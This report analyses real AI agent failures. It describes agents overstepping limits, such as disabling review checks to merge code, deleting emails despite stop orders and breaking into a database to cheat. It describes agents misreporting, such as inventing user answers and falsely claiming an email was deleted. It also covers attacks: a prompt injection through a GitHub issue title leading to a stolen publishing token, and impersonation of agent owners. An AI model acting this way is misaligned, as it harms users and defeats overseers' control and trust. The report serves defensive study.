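The low count could still partly reflect how few of these failures occurred, since many of the posts date from 2025, when fewer people probably used sub-agents. The category also includes needless sub-agents, so some of the 42 are complaints about cost, which leaves even fewer about excessive permissions.

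### Rates from complete transcripts

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* can report failure rates because it also covers sessions in which nothing went wrong. It examined 8,600 transcripts of real coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. A language model judged each transcript against written criteria, and a second model challenged every finding that the first rated severe.

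In the public sessions, agents seriously weakened or bypassed a check on their own work 1.9% of the time and seriously overstated their success 1.8% of the time. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.0% and 0.1%. The reason for the gap isn't clear, and a firm would be unwise to assume either pair of rates applies to its own agents.

In one of the severe cases, an agent bypassed the preconditions for changing a software project's main code, which were an approving review and a passing automated check. The agent switched off both requirements, merged its change without a review, and switched them back on. An enforcement point can't restrain an agent whose permissions let it change the enforcement point's settings.

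In another severe case, a planning agent was supposed to ask its user about a software product and record the answers in a file that later agents in the chain would treat as settled. The tool for asking questions was broken, and all sixteen questions came back unanswered. Each time, the agent made up a choice and attributed it to the user. It then wrote the choices into the file and presented a summary of a dozen product decisions. When the user asked why no questions had appeared and where the answers came from, the agent admitted inventing them. The change was easy to reverse, so the harm was small.

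In this case, false conditions appeared in a file that the next agent had no reason to question, and copying them accurately would only have passed them on. Most research on handoffs focuses on the loss of genuine conditions. The firm could reduce the risk of false ones by keeping its own answers in a record that the planning agent can read but not write to.

### An instruction lost in an inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, ran an agent on her real inbox after weeks of trying it on a test inbox. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal AI agents. She asked what it would archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails. In her posts, which Willison reproduced, Yue wrote that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction when it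 compressed its history.

This failure involved a single agent, although the mechanism resembles a bad handoff. Yue's explanation, that a summary left out her instruction, is plausible because Wang and colleagues produced the same failure under controlled conditions. But she diagnosed it afterwards, and the screenshot she posted shows the deletions, not the summary.

Compaction doesn't explain everything. At 6:01 pm Yue wrote "Do not do that", and she sent two more orders to stop in the next two minutes. The deletions continued, and she ended up running to the computer to stop the agent. An earlier compaction can't have removed her messages, because she had only just sent them. Perhaps the software didn't show them to the model until it had finished its current work, or perhaps the model saw them and carried on. It would help to know which, because a more reliable stop button would fix the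 first problem but not necessarily the second.

The case also changed as others retold it. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox. The OECD's database of AI incidents has an entry titled *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), whose AI-generated summary puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The entry classes the case as an agent ignoring a safety rule, but by Yue's account, the agent no longer had the rule. Anyone who used the database to count causes would record this case as disobedience, and might overlook the simple remedy of storing rules outside the agent's own summary.

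### The Cline package

In December 2025 the maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, added a second agent, running on Claude, to handle bug reports on GitHub, which hosts the project's code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands on the machine it used. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), a stranger could therefore trick the agent into running code by putting instructions in a report's title. The agent could read the project's code but not change it. However, it shared temporary storage with the automated process that published new versions each night, and that process held the publishing credentials.

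The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026. He writes in *Clinejection* (2026) that he sent several more messages but Cline did not fix it, and he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers download the package. The page Cline used to check its work listed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked. The next day Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working credentials. He told Cline, which replied that it had revoked all the old tokens.

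On 17 February an unknown party used the exposed token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw on the user's machine. It stayed up for about eight hours. *LWN* reported about 4,000 downloads in *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Microsoft's security team noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day, according to *The Hacker News* (2026). The damage was limited because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the intruder changed nothing else.

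Nobody asked the bug-report agent to publish anything, so this wasn't a delegation chain in the usual sense. The danger was that control could pass from one process to another through storage they shared. Narrowing the agent's own credential did not help, just as giving C a read-only credential would not help if C could alter a file that A later runs.

The publishing credentials also allowed more than was necessary. Khan points out that the tokens for nightly test versions could also publish ordinary releases, because of how the registries assign permissions. To separate the two, Cline would have had to publish its test versions under a different name with separate credentials.

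The failed revocation matters as much as the original flaw. Cline's token kept working for eight days after the company thought it had revoked it, whereas a vendor that updates its list of cancelled credentials every hour leaves a gap of at most an hour. Cline now tests whether an old credential still works instead of relying on the management page, and it no longer uses long-lived npm tokens.

The explanation of how the intruder got the token is still an inference. Cline's post-mortem describes only what an attacker could have done. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the shared storage around the start of February. He calls the bug-report agent the most obvious way in, but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. Two later accounts nevertheless present that route as established: an *LWN* item that summarises another company's blog post, and *Agent Compromised by Agent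 To Deploy an Agent*, which describes a chain of three agents.

### Agents that obey strangers

In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead six OpenClaw agents that had email accounts, a shared chat server and control of their own virtual machines. Each agent had an owner, and *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes what happened when people other than the owner gave an agent instructions.

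The agents carried out most requests that didn't look harmful, whoever made them. One researcher claimed to be short of time and got an agent he didn't own to give him a list of 124 emails, and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email but disclosed the number when asked for the whole email. Similarly, C might get staff addresses from B by asking for "the original message".

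One agent's suspicion of an impostor didn't carry over to a new conversation. When a researcher changed his display name to the owner's in a channel where the agent already knew him, the agent checked his account number and refused. He then opened a new private channel under the same name, and the agent accepted him as the owner, deleted its own memory files and gave him administrative access.

Unsafe rules also spread between agents. A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to co-write a "constitution" for the chat server and save a link to the document in its memory. He could still edit the document and later added instructions to it. Ash refused to follow them about half the time, but complied in every case after he reworded them. Its actions included removing people from the server. When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash sent them the link and explained the rules without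 anyone telling it to. Shapira and colleagues do not document any other agent obeying the rules.

Other attempts to use agents this way failed. One agent decoded a hidden message that would have told other agents to send data to an outsider, and refused to post it. Two agents rejected an email whose sender claimed to be their owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. They were right to reject it, but they checked the claim by asking that same chat account, and each treated the other's agreement as confirmation. Similarly, if A and B both rely on C's status report, B's signature on it gives A little extra evidence that the report is true.

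In another case from the study, Ash told a researcher that it had deleted a confidential email, but it had only wiped its local mail program. Ash's owner found the email still in the online mailbox. A firm that needs C to erase staff addresses should therefore ask for evidence from the system that stored them.

These cases show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. The researchers were looking for weaknesses and needed only one example of each. They also did not follow OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly.

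### Incidents that companies disclose

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a catalogue of cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. The catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, listed 44 cases in June 2026. Each case has a score for overreach (how far the agent went beyond its intended scope) and one for deception (what it did to avoid detection). Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. A language model then ranks the incidents within each tier.

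Of the 44 incidents, 25 had elements of both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased its logs, so METR believes routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents.

The catalogue contains little about delegation chains, partly because METR's progress report (2026) defines overreach by how far an agent "knowingly" went beyond the user's boundaries. An agent that never received a constraint can't knowingly break it, so a failure caused by a bad handoff would usually fall outside the definition.

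The list also depends on who publishes. METR took 18 incidents from its own evaluations, choosing those it found most interesting. Another 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that asked to stay anonymous. Anthropic's large share reflects how much it discloses and isn't evidence that its models misbehave more often. METR also can't rule out far more serious incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

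Further incidents occurred during evaluations in 2026. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that agents tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sometimes exceeded their instructions even when they could have finished the task as intended. Transluce mentions an internal OpenAI agent that broke into a database at the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on a test. After that incident, METR called for independent investigations into the causes of such behaviour, according to The Decoder. The investigations would establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active.

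### Shared keys and missing records

An investigator can reconstruct what happened in a delegation chain only if the logs distinguish one agent from another. That requires each agent to have its own credentials, and surveys suggest that many agents lack them.

About three-quarters of organisations surveyed by SANS, which trains security staff, already use AI agents that need credentials, according to ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates*. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the most common credentials were static API keys (long-lived passwords for software), usernames with passwords, and shared service accounts. Of the respondents, 44% used or planned to use static keys. Only 21% of organisations kept a real-time register of their agents. The Alliance ran the survey with Strata, which sells identity software and benefits if companies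 worry about such results.

The evidence on credentials between agents is weaker still. A blog post, *45.6% of AI Agents Share Credentials*, takes its figures from a report by another vendor, AGAT Software, which gives results from a survey of more than 900 executives and practitioners. The 45.6% is the share of technical teams that rely on shared keys between agents, not the share of agents, as the title suggests. The survey also found that 25.5% of deployed agents could create and instruct other agents.

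Broad credentials can also lead to a breach even when no agent misbehaves. An employee of the cloud company Vercel gave an outside AI tool more OAuth access than it needed. Someone later compromised the tool's vendor, and that access became a way into Vercel's internal systems, according to the Identity Defined Security Alliance's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security*.

If B and C share one key for the firm's purchasing system, they have the same permissions, and the firm can't tell from the log whether C was involved in an order to the wrong vendor.
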